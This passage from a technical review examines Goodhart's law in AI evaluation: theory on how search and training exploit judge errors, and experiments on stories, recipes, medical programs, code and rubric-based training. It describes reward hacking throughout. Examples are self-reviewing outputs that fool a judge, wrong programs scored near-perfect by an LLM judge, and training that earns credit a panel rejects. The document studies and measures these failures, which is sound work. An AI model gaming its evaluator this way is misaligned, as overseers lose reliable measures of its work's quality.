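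Now suppose one candidate in 200 is an exploit, an opening that includes a glowing review of itself. The judge gives it a 6, but its quality is −1. The other candidates are as before.

| Candidates (K) | Score, no exploit | Quality, no exploit | Score, with exploit | Quality, with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.36 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.51 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.99 | −0.93 |

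Without the exploit, half of every winning score is error, but searching more candidates always improves the result. With the exploit, expected quality peaks at about 1.11 with 25 candidates, then declines, and by about 220 candidates the search does no better than picking at random. The winning scores keep rising even as quality falls, and they are higher in the pool with the exploit, where the results are worse.

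The turn occurs because the best ordinary candidate improves slowly, by about 0.7 points of quality between K = 10 and K = 100, while the chance that the pool contains an exploit rises quickly. That chance is 1 − 0.995^K, which goes from 5% to 39% over the same range and reaches 99% at K = 1,000. An exploit in the pool almost always wins, because only about one ordinary candidate in 90,000 scores above 6. At least one does in about 1% of searches with 1,000 candidates. If the exploit won every time it appeared, the last figure in the table would be −0.98 instead of −0.93.

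The exploit also shows why v can be larger than the variance. Adding the exploit raises the variance of the error only from 1 to 1.24. Using 1.24 as v would limit the expected overstatement at K = 1,000 to about 4.2, but the true value is 6.9. To meet the definition, v has to be about 4.6, which gives a limit of about 8. Someone who checks the judge on 100 candidates has a 61% chance of seeing no exploit, and would then conclude that they are sampling from the first pool.

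### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018 that Goodhart's law covers four mechanisms. The pool without the exploit is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, where taller players tend to be better but the tallest candidate is rarely the best.

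In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes candidates beyond the range where the correlation between score and quality held. Among ordinary medical answers, the longer ones may be more complete, but a five-page answer makes the advice hard to find. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the search grows. The self-reviewing story is an example, since small searches rarely find it.

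The *causal* variant arises when the score and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains, changing one may then not change the other. For example, careful writers cite sources, but adding citations to a careless answer does not make it careful. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure, as when a writer who knows the judge tailors the text to it.

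If the error is purely regressional, the user can discount the winning score and keep searching. Discounting doesn't help against an exploit, because the search has already discarded the better candidates.

### Why the tails of the error matter

The harm an extensive search can do depends largely on rare, extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Other distributions, such as the normal, are *light-tailed*.

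*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how expected quality changes as a search raises the minimum score for accepting a candidate, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, expected quality eventually falls back to that of an unselected candidate. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

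The two cases differ because extreme scores usually come from good candidates with fairly large errors when errors are normal, but from ordinary candidates with enormous errors when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose quality is standard normal and the probability density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size. Expected quality at a high score s is then roughly 4/s, or 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.1 at a score of 40. With standard normal errors, it would be 5 and 20 at those scores.

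*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the score's errors are exponentially distributed, expected quality rises and then stays level as selection on the score gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law instead, expected quality rises and then drops back towards the average of unselected candidates. If quality also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail, and the score remains an excellent guide when quality does.

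Strict selection may therefore fail even when score and quality are highly correlated. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. In the pool without the exploit, the correlation is only 0.71, yet picking the best of 1,000 works well. A judge's agreement with experts on ordinary candidates is thus a poor guide to how strictly a search can safely select.

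Independence is a convenient assumption, but evaluators probably violate it, since work that exploits a judge is often poor work. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When quality and error are jointly normal and quality has the larger variance, expected quality above a high score threshold m still grows, roughly as

m × (Var(q) + c) / (Var(q) + Var(e) + 2c),

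where c is the covariance of quality and error. The condition on the variances matters. If quality has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction equals −0.25. The judge then overrates bad candidates so strongly that quality falls as the score rises, even though no tail is heavy.

Selection does worse when errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors fall mainly on poor candidates and selection drives quality to its minimum. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, expected quality falls without limit because the error has a heavier tail for worse candidates, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality.

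Light-tailed errors guarantee a good result only when the number of candidates is very large. The errors in the pool with the exploit are light-tailed, but expected quality passes its earlier peak only beyond about 60,000 candidates, when enough ordinary ones score above 6. At a million candidates it is about 3.4. A user who stops at 1,000 would not see this recovery. If the judge's scale ends at 6, ordinary candidates can't overtake the exploit, so expected quality never recovers.

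Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, which are models trained to predict what people prefer. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by another language model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for strings that it would overrate raised the score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. This suggests light tails, but only indirectly, because they observed the scores and not the errors.

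### Measured curves of over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings for so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

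They measured optimisation pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which indicates how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. For best-of-K selection, it is log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 1.40 for 10 candidates, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

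d × (α − βd) for best-of-K selection, and

d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the scores.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-K curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

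Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. The pool without the exploit supports their reasoning. Its expected quality is 0.92 to 0.94 times d for all three values of K in the table, so the relationship is almost linear and β is near zero. Independent normal errors therefore cannot explain the decline they observed. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart in models of that time and warned that it might break the pattern.

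Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger answer-writing model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The experiment's main weakness is that it treats a large reward model's score, the gold score, as the truth. It shows how a small reward model departs from a large one, but Gao and colleagues note that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. If both models overrate long answers, the gold score rises with length and the experiment can't detect the error. True quality could then peak earlier than the gold score does.

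Later work found similar curves with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic fit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, their version explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It is thus well established that quality rises and then falls when the score is one that a model learned from another model, but none of these experiments shows where quality would peak if people judged it.

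### Which regimes are possible

Khalaf and colleagues describe four regimes for methods that select among a model's outputs without retraining it. As selection becomes stricter, true quality may improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve. They link the regime to how quality changes with the score at each end of the score range. For example, if quality rises with the score among the lowest-scoring candidates but falls among the highest-scoring, the quality of the selected outputs first improves and then declines as selection tightens.

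Their theorem states that, for any bounded measure of quality, the curve can change direction at most once. The pool with the exploit shows that this is too general. Its expected quality rises until about 25 candidates, falls below zero, and then recovers to 3.4 at a million. Quality could be bounded, for example by capping it at 10 in either direction, without noticeably changing these figures. By the criterion of the two ends, quality in this pool should improve throughout. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with the number of candidates. The curve does have a single peak if average quality rises with the score up to some point and only falls beyond it.

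Khalaf and colleagues also propose HedgeTune, a procedure that does not depend on the general theorem. It estimates the best number of candidates from a sample with both scores and true quality. It can also tune soft selection, which picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). As λ increases, the choice goes from almost random to effectively always the top-scoring candidate. In one test, they made a scorer wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved roughly 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score.

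*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, and calls for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. HedgeTune doesn't refute that claim, because it needs measurements of true quality. In both cases, the scores alone cannot show where true quality peaks. An independent check also needs a sample large enough to contain the exploits that a longer search would find.

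*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar pattern for AI agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective. In its model, random behaviour is safe, the right amount of capability produces valuable outcomes, and extreme capability leads to catastrophe. The result assumes that competently pursuing an arbitrary objective is far worse than acting at random. That may be true of an agent that can reshape its surroundings, but a search through story openings cannot do this.

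### Selection, prompts and weights compared

In best-of-K selection, K is a natural measure of pressure, but prompt revision and training have no equivalent. Wahi therefore compares the three by their KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-K selection, this divergence is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, as given above. Limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits gives no useful bound on the divergence. In training, a penalty on the divergence limits it directly, but without one it can keep growing.

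A ceiling on divergence limits how much the average error can grow. Wahi shows that if all errors lie within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M × √(divergence/2). For the best of 10 candidates, this limit is 0.84M. From 20 candidates on, it exceeds M, the largest possible change, and so gives no protection.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score is heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach any average score while its divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily small. It only has to produce an output with an enormous score very occasionally. A small divergence shows that most outputs have barely changed, but the average score can still depend on the few that have, so limiting divergence does not protect against gaming.

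Wahi illustrates the comparison with a calculation over five possible outputs, labelled a to e. The starting model produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Output c is the best, and the starting model averages 0.31. Wahi computes best-of-K selection exactly but represents the other two methods with simple families of distributions, a flexible one for training and a restricted one for prompts.

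One faulty scorer overrates the rare outputs d and e. Selecting with it raises true quality to 0.68 with eight candidates, but as the number of candidates K grows, selection picks e more and more often and true quality approaches 0.1. The stand-in for training peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The stand-in for prompts ends at 0.60 because its restrictions keep it from concentrating on e.

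Another faulty scorer gives 0.9 to the worthless output a, which the starting model already produces half the time. All three methods make the results worse. Even with the restricted family, true quality falls to 0.04 while the score reaches 0.87. These calculations use invented numbers and stand-ins, so they can't show how real training or prompt revision behaves. They do show that no ranking of the methods by safety holds in every case, because a restriction that keeps a search away from a rare exploit doesn't help against a common one.

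## Experiments that search with a judged score

How much an evaluator's errors harm a search depends on which outputs it misjudges, and calculation alone cannot determine that. An experiment can help if it measures the results with both the score that guided the search and an independent check. Five studies from 2023 to 2026 did this for stories, recipes, medical decisions and short programs, though their checks varied widely in strength.

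### QDAIF: stories and opinions in a grid

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Bradley, Dai and colleagues had one language model write short texts and another judge them. Their system, QDAIF, searches for a varied collection rather than a single best text, and stores the texts in a row of 20 boxes. For opinions on eating vegetables, the row runs from negative to positive. For stories about a spy and a politician, it runs either from horror to romance or from a tragic ending to a happy one. Another version uses a 10 × 10 grid to combine the two story scales.

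Each of the 2,000 steps starts by putting stored texts into a prompt as examples. A model with 13 billion parameters writes a new text, and the judge answers two kinds of question about it. The first kind, such as whether the text is a romance or a horror story, determines its category. The second is whether it is a good text on the topic, and the fitness comes from the probability of "yes". The new text enters the collection if its category is empty or if it scores higher than the text already there, so tragic stories don't compete with happy ones.

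Bradley and colleagues compared QDAIF with four simpler methods by adding up the highest judge's score in each box. Over five runs with different random seeds, QDAIF's totals were significantly higher. But each replacement in the search raises this total, so the result mainly shows that the search optimises well.

As an independent check, six people, all co-authors or their colleagues, rated texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. They also sorted each text into one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither. Two people read each text, which gave 280 ratings in all. A method's human score is the sum of its average ratings in each category, so a missing category lowers the score. The maximum is 1.

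| Method | Average human rating | Human score for quality and variety |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |
| Fixed prompt with three examples, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Search for quality alone | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Random search | 3.30 | 0.606 |

QDAIF beat the other searches, but a fixed prompt did about as well overall without any search, because the raters gave full marks to all five of its opinion texts. On the two story tasks, QDAIF scored 0.77 and 0.93, while the fixed prompt scored 0.65 on both. Each score comes from five texts from a single run, so even large differences could be due to chance.

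Human ratings rose with the judge's score over most of its range, but between 0.995 and 1 the relationship disappeared. This kind of search pushes scores into that range, because a new text must outscore the one already in its box to replace it. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had come to exploit phrasings the judge scored highly. Even without such exploitation, the difference between a probability of 0.996 and one of 0.999 may carry no information about a story.

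Better evidence of gaming comes from runs that started without the hand-written examples. The judge's totals were similar with and without them, but the human score was 0.383 without them, about half of the 0.772 that QDAIF reached with them. Many of the low-rated texts repeated fragments of the prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece", or began with irrelevant titles. The judge and the human raters also disagreed about a larger writing model. When the model had 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, the judge's total was lower, but the average human rating rose from 3.43 to 4.03.

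Bradley and colleagues compared the judge with a surrogate that takes less compute, an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The surrogate scored an opinion by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the winning texts closely resembled that phrase. In four matched set-ups, people rated texts from the surrogate's searches 1.3 to 2.3 on average and texts from the judge's searches 1.7 to 4.3, with the judge's texts rated higher in every pair. The judge was therefore harder to game than a simple measure of similarity. The comparison covers only the opinions, with five texts per set-up, and a surrogate trained on human ratings might have done better.

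Another experiment used GPT-4 both to write poems and to rate them from 1 to 10. With 25 combinations of genre and tone, the search reached a total score of 130, while 200 unguided poems reached 76. But asking GPT-4 for a random genre and tone each time did as well as the best version of the search. There are no human ratings of the poems.

Later systems report higher totals. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports 63.3 for its own method on creative writing and 44.8 for QDAIF. These totals can also be inflated, because a collection of overrated texts has a high total. *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for book recommendations, avoids this problem by using people's star ratings on Goodreads as the measure of quality. For one reader profile, the full method raised the diversity of the recommended books from 0.463 to 0.480 compared with a version that sought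 only novelty, while the average rating stayed about the same (4.15 and 4.17 out of 5). This method requires candidates that people have already rated, so it cannot score newly written stories.

### StorySpark: premises that a second model re-rated

StorySpark, the story-premise search whose Pareto ranking appeared earlier, builds each premise one part at a time: a background, a main character, an event, an ending and a twist. At each step, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes several versions of the next part and writes out each unfinished premise as a sentence. The same model then scores the sentence from 0 to 100 for fascination, completeness and originality, with a short comment on each. The prompts used to revise a version or combine two versions include these comments.

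StorySpark's search keeps about a third of the candidates at each step. For each of 14 genres, its default settings imply about 1,600 scored fragments, which lead to 288 finished premises. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 of the finished premises with 1,000 from each of six other sources. On scores from the same judge used in the search, StorySpark led the strongest rival, a plain prompt with a few example premises, by 1.21 points overall and 4.41 on originality.

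GPT-5.2, which took no part in the search, then re-rated the same premises. The overall lead was almost unchanged at 1.24 points, and the lead on originality grew to 6.61. This is good evidence that StorySpark had not mainly exploited quirks of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, since such a lead should have shrunk under a different model. Pairwise comparisons gave a less clear result. GPT-5.2 slightly preferred StorySpark in direct matches with each rival, but the example prompt came first in its overall Elo ranking. The comparisons were also unstable, since when DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 5,600 pairs in both orders, its two verdicts conflicted for 42% of them. Yang and colleagues counted these as ties.

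Four students rated 20 premises from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing the source. The students knew the researchers but had no part in the project. Their ratings agree with the judge's scores on originality but not on fascination:

| Source of the premises | Fascination: search judge | Fascination: people | Originality: search judge | Originality: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
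| StorySpark | 87.8 | 2.70 | 83.4 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.7 | not rated | 79.0 | not rated |
| MoPS, an earlier system | 87.1 | 2.90 | 77.8 | 2.66 |
| Titles of Reddit writing prompts | 82.3 | 2.81 | 56.4 | 2.29 |
| Storium game descriptions | 79.8 | 2.15 | 56.4 | 1.88 |

The judge ranked StorySpark first for fascination, but people ranked it third, behind even the Reddit titles. Averaged over all three qualities, StorySpark scored 3.30 and MoPS 3.20, a difference too small to trust with 20 premises each. StorySpark's lead on originality is larger and appears with both judges and people. The low originality scores of the Reddit titles and game descriptions need some caution, because the search judge is instructed to give any incomplete premise a 0 for originality, even if the idea is clever.

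The experiment doesn't show whether the step-by-step search is better than plain selection. The example prompt produced its premises without any selection, while StorySpark filtered and revised its candidates five times. A fairer comparison would generate about 1,600 premises per genre with the example prompt and have the same judge keep the best 288. Removing StorySpark's revision steps lowered its scores, but those scores came from the judge used in the search.

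Yang and colleagues also expanded 100 premises per method into full stories with the same writing model. StorySpark's stories ranked first with both language-model judges, so its advantage with such judges extends beyond the premise, but people did not rate the stories.

### Recipes for a cooking contest

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) used the FunSearch loop to invent recipes for the Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American cooking contest. The system discards any recipe that breaks its rules, for example by using more than ten ingredients. A language model scores the rest from 1 to 5. The recipe's taste, appearance, creativity and crowd appeal make up 70% of the score. The other 30% is for an accompanying personal story, judged on passion, family values and its link to the recipe.

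After the search, four language models rated the best recipe of each run for creativity, using four criteria adapted from a psychological test: the richness, variety and originality of ideas, and the amount of detail. The score that guided the search rose from 4.00 with a single round of generation to 4.71 with repeated search, while the creativity rating stayed at about 4.1.

Longer searches did not help either. Runs of 5, 15 and 30 iterations had average creativity ratings of 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93. Thirty human entries to the contest averaged 3.64. Anderson and colleagues do not explain why these runs averaged less than 4.1, so the figures from the two comparisons should not be combined.

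This is weaker evidence of gaming than it may seem, because creativity is only one of the four recipe criteria and the personal story does not count in the final rating. The search may have made the recipes more appealing or the stories more touching, which the creativity rating would not measure. It may also have found recipes that only sound appealing. One recipe from a 30-iteration run tops crescent rolls with tomatoes cooked in yuzu juice, crispy prosciutto, and whipped cream flavoured with matcha and Parmesan. The rubric includes taste, but nobody cooked the dish, so the language model's taste score is a guess.

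In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues varied the randomness of the writing model and the size of the scorer. Across 180 results, searches guided by an 8-billion-parameter model produced recipes rated 0.16 points higher for creativity, on the five-point scale, than searches guided by a 17-billion-parameter model. The difference was statistically significant but small, since scorer size and randomness together explained only about 2% of the variation in creativity. More randomness did not improve the overall rating.

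The 17-billion model was one of the two scorers used in the searches, one of the four final judges, and the model on which the recipe writer was based. If it favoured its own choices, this overlap would have helped the searches it guided, but those searches did worse, so the overlap cannot explain the smaller model's advantage. It is a bigger problem for the comparison with the human entries, because one of the judges was rating recipes written by a version of itself.

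The human benchmark also has a weakness, since the models scored the contest's winning recipe near the top of the 30 entries but not first. Their scores therefore partly matched the judges' preferences, but people would still need to taste the new recipes to learn whether the search improved them.

### Medical decisions scored with known answers

Labelled cases remove the judge from the score. Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, evolved programs that call a language model to make medical decisions. The search could change the prompts and, in most of the tasks, also the rules for voting, looking up references or asking further questions. Each task had its own fitness function, computed from the known answers:

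| Task | Fitness | Cases used for the score | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency of written cases, three levels | 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × share of emergencies recognised | 45 | 48 cases from a separate study |
| Urgency of emergency patients, five levels | 0.65 × exact answers + 0.25 × answers that are exact or one level too urgent + 0.10 × share of the most urgent cases recognised | fresh samples from 25,330 | 2,000 reserved cases |
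| Consultation with follow-up questions | share of correct final answers, averaged with earlier results from the same line of programs | 50 per candidate | 140 cases from another benchmark |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | share of correct answers | 100 images | 624 test images |

The 45 written cases show how a search can exploit a score even when every label is correct. Accuracy on them rose from 77.3% with the best initial program to 87.1% with the best evolved one, and the share of emergencies recognised rose from 60% to 97%. On the 48 new cases, the evolved program's accuracy was only 75.1%, compared with 82.2% for the initial program. The evolved program recognised every emergency among them but sent too many other patients to emergency care. The initial program scored higher on the new cases even under the search's own formula, which rewards recognising emergencies, by about 0.84 to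 0.79.

The error here comes from the small sample. The user wants a program that works for patients in general, but the score measures accuracy on only 45 cases, so each case is worth 2.2 percentage points. The search ran for 600 generations with eight new programs in each, and some of those 4,800 programs will fit the peculiarities of the 45 cases.

In the same study, Sviridov and colleagues also ran the evolved program with three other language models on the same 45 cases, and its accuracy stayed at 86% to 87%. The program depended little on the model, but this test could not show whether it depended on the cases.

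The search on emergency patients gave a more reliable result. It scored each program on a fresh random sample from the large pool, chose among the finalists with 460 further cases, and used the 2,000 reserved cases only at the end. The best evolved program gave the exact urgency level in 62.0% of the reserved cases, compared with 56.7% for the best hand-written program. The improvement is real on these historical records, but the patient descriptions come partly from discharge notes and may contain facts nobody knew when the patient arrived.

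A program can do well on reserved cases from the same source and still have a serious flaw. Another evolved program recognised 80% of the most urgent patients in the reserved cases, compared with 30% for the best hand-written program. One of its rules treated very low blood pressure as an emergency, which looked medically sound in the emergency records. But the written cases have no separate field for blood pressure, so when Sviridov and colleagues ran the program on them, it read the missing value as zero and classified all 93 cases as emergencies.

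The consultation task shows how much a noisy score can reduce accuracy. Testing every program on every case was too expensive, so each was tested on a planned batch of 50. Half were random, ten came from its parent's earlier tests and 15 were cases that previous programs had often failed. The system also averaged each program's result with those of its ancestors, so that a weak program could not enter the collection because of one lucky batch. With the smallest model, accuracy was 48.2% with both planned batches and averaging, 44.8% with averaging alone and 43.0% with neither. On the separate benchmark of 140 cases, the evolved program answered 63.8% correctly, compared with 57.4% for the best existing strategy.

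For the X-rays, the search could change only the prompt. With the smaller of two models and the coarsest images, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 68.0%. Exactly 37.5% of the test images were normal, and the other reported figures confirm that the initial prompt made the model call every image normal. Always answering "pneumonia" would score 62.5%. The search did find something useful, but most of the 30-point gain came from no longer calling every image normal. With the larger model and the sharpest images, the gain was about one point.

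Known answers also let researchers count different kinds of mistakes separately. The share of cases recognised at each urgency level revealed the shift towards false emergencies, which average accuracy would have hidden. Researchers must still decide which mistakes matter most when they set the weights in the fitness function, because the labels don't determine this.

### Programs with hidden tests

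Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, put a language-model judge back into the score but chose tasks where programs could check the judge's work. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, used through G-Eval, a ready-made judging method in the open-source package DeepEval, and set up as the documentation recommends, with written evaluation steps and a rubric. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks. Half of each solution's score was its pass rate on visible tests, and half was the judge's score.

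Each run produced 96 candidates in 12 rounds of eight. The two best candidates in each round served as the starting point for the next. A second set of tests, hidden from the search, checked every candidate. Gozel counted a candidate as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. On this task, 90 of 96 candidates in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second were wrong but highly scored. The typical bug also merged ranges that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and none of the visible tests would expose it. The judge identified the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In the final round, the solutions received an average score of about 0.97 but passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks.

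In two runs on a task about reading durations, 37 and 41 candidates were wrong but scored highly. Both runs recovered by the final round. The other two tasks showed no gaming because the writing model solved them from the start.

Gozel set a rule for admitting tasks before the experiment, but it excluded all four tasks. One was too easy to produce a gap, and the hidden tests for the other three looked too coarse to measure one. Gozel reported all four anyway and called the rule a design error. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often such gaming happens. The absence of gaming on two tasks is also weak evidence, because the hidden tests for at least one of them looked too coarse.

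The result on merging ranges still holds after the exclusion. Coarse tests can miss wrong programs, but they do not make correct programs fail. Gozel compared each hidden check with the task descriptions and found two that required something the descriptions did not mention. Dropping both does not change any count of gamed candidates. It is therefore safe to conclude that an ordinary search with a standard judge can fill up with wrong programs that score almost perfectly, as happened in both runs.

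It is less certain how much the search itself contributed. In the second run only three candidates were not gamed, so at least five of the first eight must already have been wrong and highly scored. The writing model made this mistake by default and the judge scored it highly, so the search did not need to find a rare exploit. There is no run without selection to compare against. But the choice of judge clearly mattered. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same task, only 4 of 96 candidates were gamed, and the run ended with correct programs.

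Gozel then asked both judges to solve the task themselves, three times each. The larger model succeeded once and the smaller one all three times. The smaller judge also did better in the recipe study, but only Gozel tested an explanation, which is that a judge will reward a misunderstanding it shares with the writer. Three attempts per judge is a small sample, and Gozel tested the two models as judges on only a handful of runs.

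The same explanation accounts for the mixed results of a defence that Gozel took from earlier work, in which the judge first writes its own solution and then accepts only candidates that match it. This reduced the gamed candidates to zero in both runs on merging ranges, where the judge's solution was correct, but their number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 on durations, where its solution was wrong. One of the durations runs ended with an average score of 0.99 for programs that passed only two-thirds of the hidden checks, the same number as the judge's own solution. The defence does not work for stories or product concepts, which have no single answer for a candidate to match.

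Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators and so has an interest in finding flaws. Anyone can recompute the counts from the published tests and records. The experiment cost about £27.

### How independent the checks were

The five studies mostly kept their checks out of the search, but the checks still had some link to it:

| Study | Score that guided the search | Check | Remaining link |
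|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | A judge's probability of "yes" | Blind ratings by people | The raters were co-authors and colleagues |
| StorySpark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.2 | Both are language models applying the same criteria |
| StorySpark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Blind ratings by four students | The students knew the researchers |
| Recipes | A model with 8 or 17 billion parameters | Four language models | One of the four had also guided searches |
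| Medicine, written cases | 45 labelled cases | 48 cases from a separate study | Similar style of case |
| Medicine, emergency patients | Samples from 25,330 labelled cases | 2,000 reserved cases | Same source of records |
| Code | Visible tests and Claude Opus 4.8 | Hidden tests | Same task descriptions |

A second language model's judgement is the hardest of these checks to interpret. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), five judges, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 680 responses for creativity, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of judges. Judges from different companies largely agree, either because they recognise the same quality or because they overrate the same things. GPT-5.2's support for StorySpark fits both explanations, but the students' originality ratings favour the first.

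The human checks depend less on the tendencies of language models, but they cover few texts. QDAIF's raters read only 15 texts per method in the main comparison, so they could easily have missed a rare exploit. People also disagree. The two ratings of a QDAIF text differed by 0.9 points on average, nine times StorySpark's overall lead over MoPS on the same kind of scale.

The hidden tests covered every candidate, and a persuasive comment in the code could not change their results. They are the strongest check in the table for the errors they were written to catch, but they are available only because the task has correct answers. The separate medical cases were nearly as strong, and they reversed the result of the search. For open-ended writing, blind ratings by people with no connection to the project would come closest. Adding StorySpark's strongest rival to its human study would have made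 the comparison much more informative and required each student to read only 20 more premises.

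## Training experiments with rubrics in medicine and science

Reinforcement learning with rubrics uses the same kind of evaluator as a search. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge checks each one against that question's rubric, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers like those that scored above the group's average. This applies much more optimization pressure than a short search. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on 12,519 medical questions for five passes, with 16 answers per question in each pass, or about a million scored answers in total, while MADE scores about 13 candidates in a run. Training also changes the model's weights, so the flaws it introduces carry over to every later answer, including answers to questions that no judge has scored.

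Applying these training numbers to search is risky for two reasons. First, every question in training has its own rubric, so a trick helps only if it works across thousands of rubrics, as adding a disclaimer or lengthening a list does. A search that refines a single leaflet is scored against one rubric, so it can exploit a quirk specific to that rubric. Second, training can make a rare behavior routine, while a search with a fixed model has to find the behavior again in each run. Judges' mistakes should carry over to search better than the numbers do, because a judge grades the text however it was produced.

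### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four runs, one with a weak judge and one with a strong judge in each of medicine and science. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. As an independent check, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from the judging, not the rubric.

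A rising score can reflect better answers, undeserved credit or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it passed them at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. They then defined

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

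Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. If only two panel models reject it, the rate is zero, so the measure tends to undercount exploitation.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the original model's answers | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
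| Exploitation rate during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, every panel model would have denied about two-thirds of the new credit. Larger models had the same problem. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the medical rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

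The rate needs careful interpretation, because a judge that makes random mistakes also gives undeserved new credits, and these make up a larger share of all new credits once real progress slows. But random mistakes alone can't explain the scores. In the weak medical run, the training judge's score kept rising to the end, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36.

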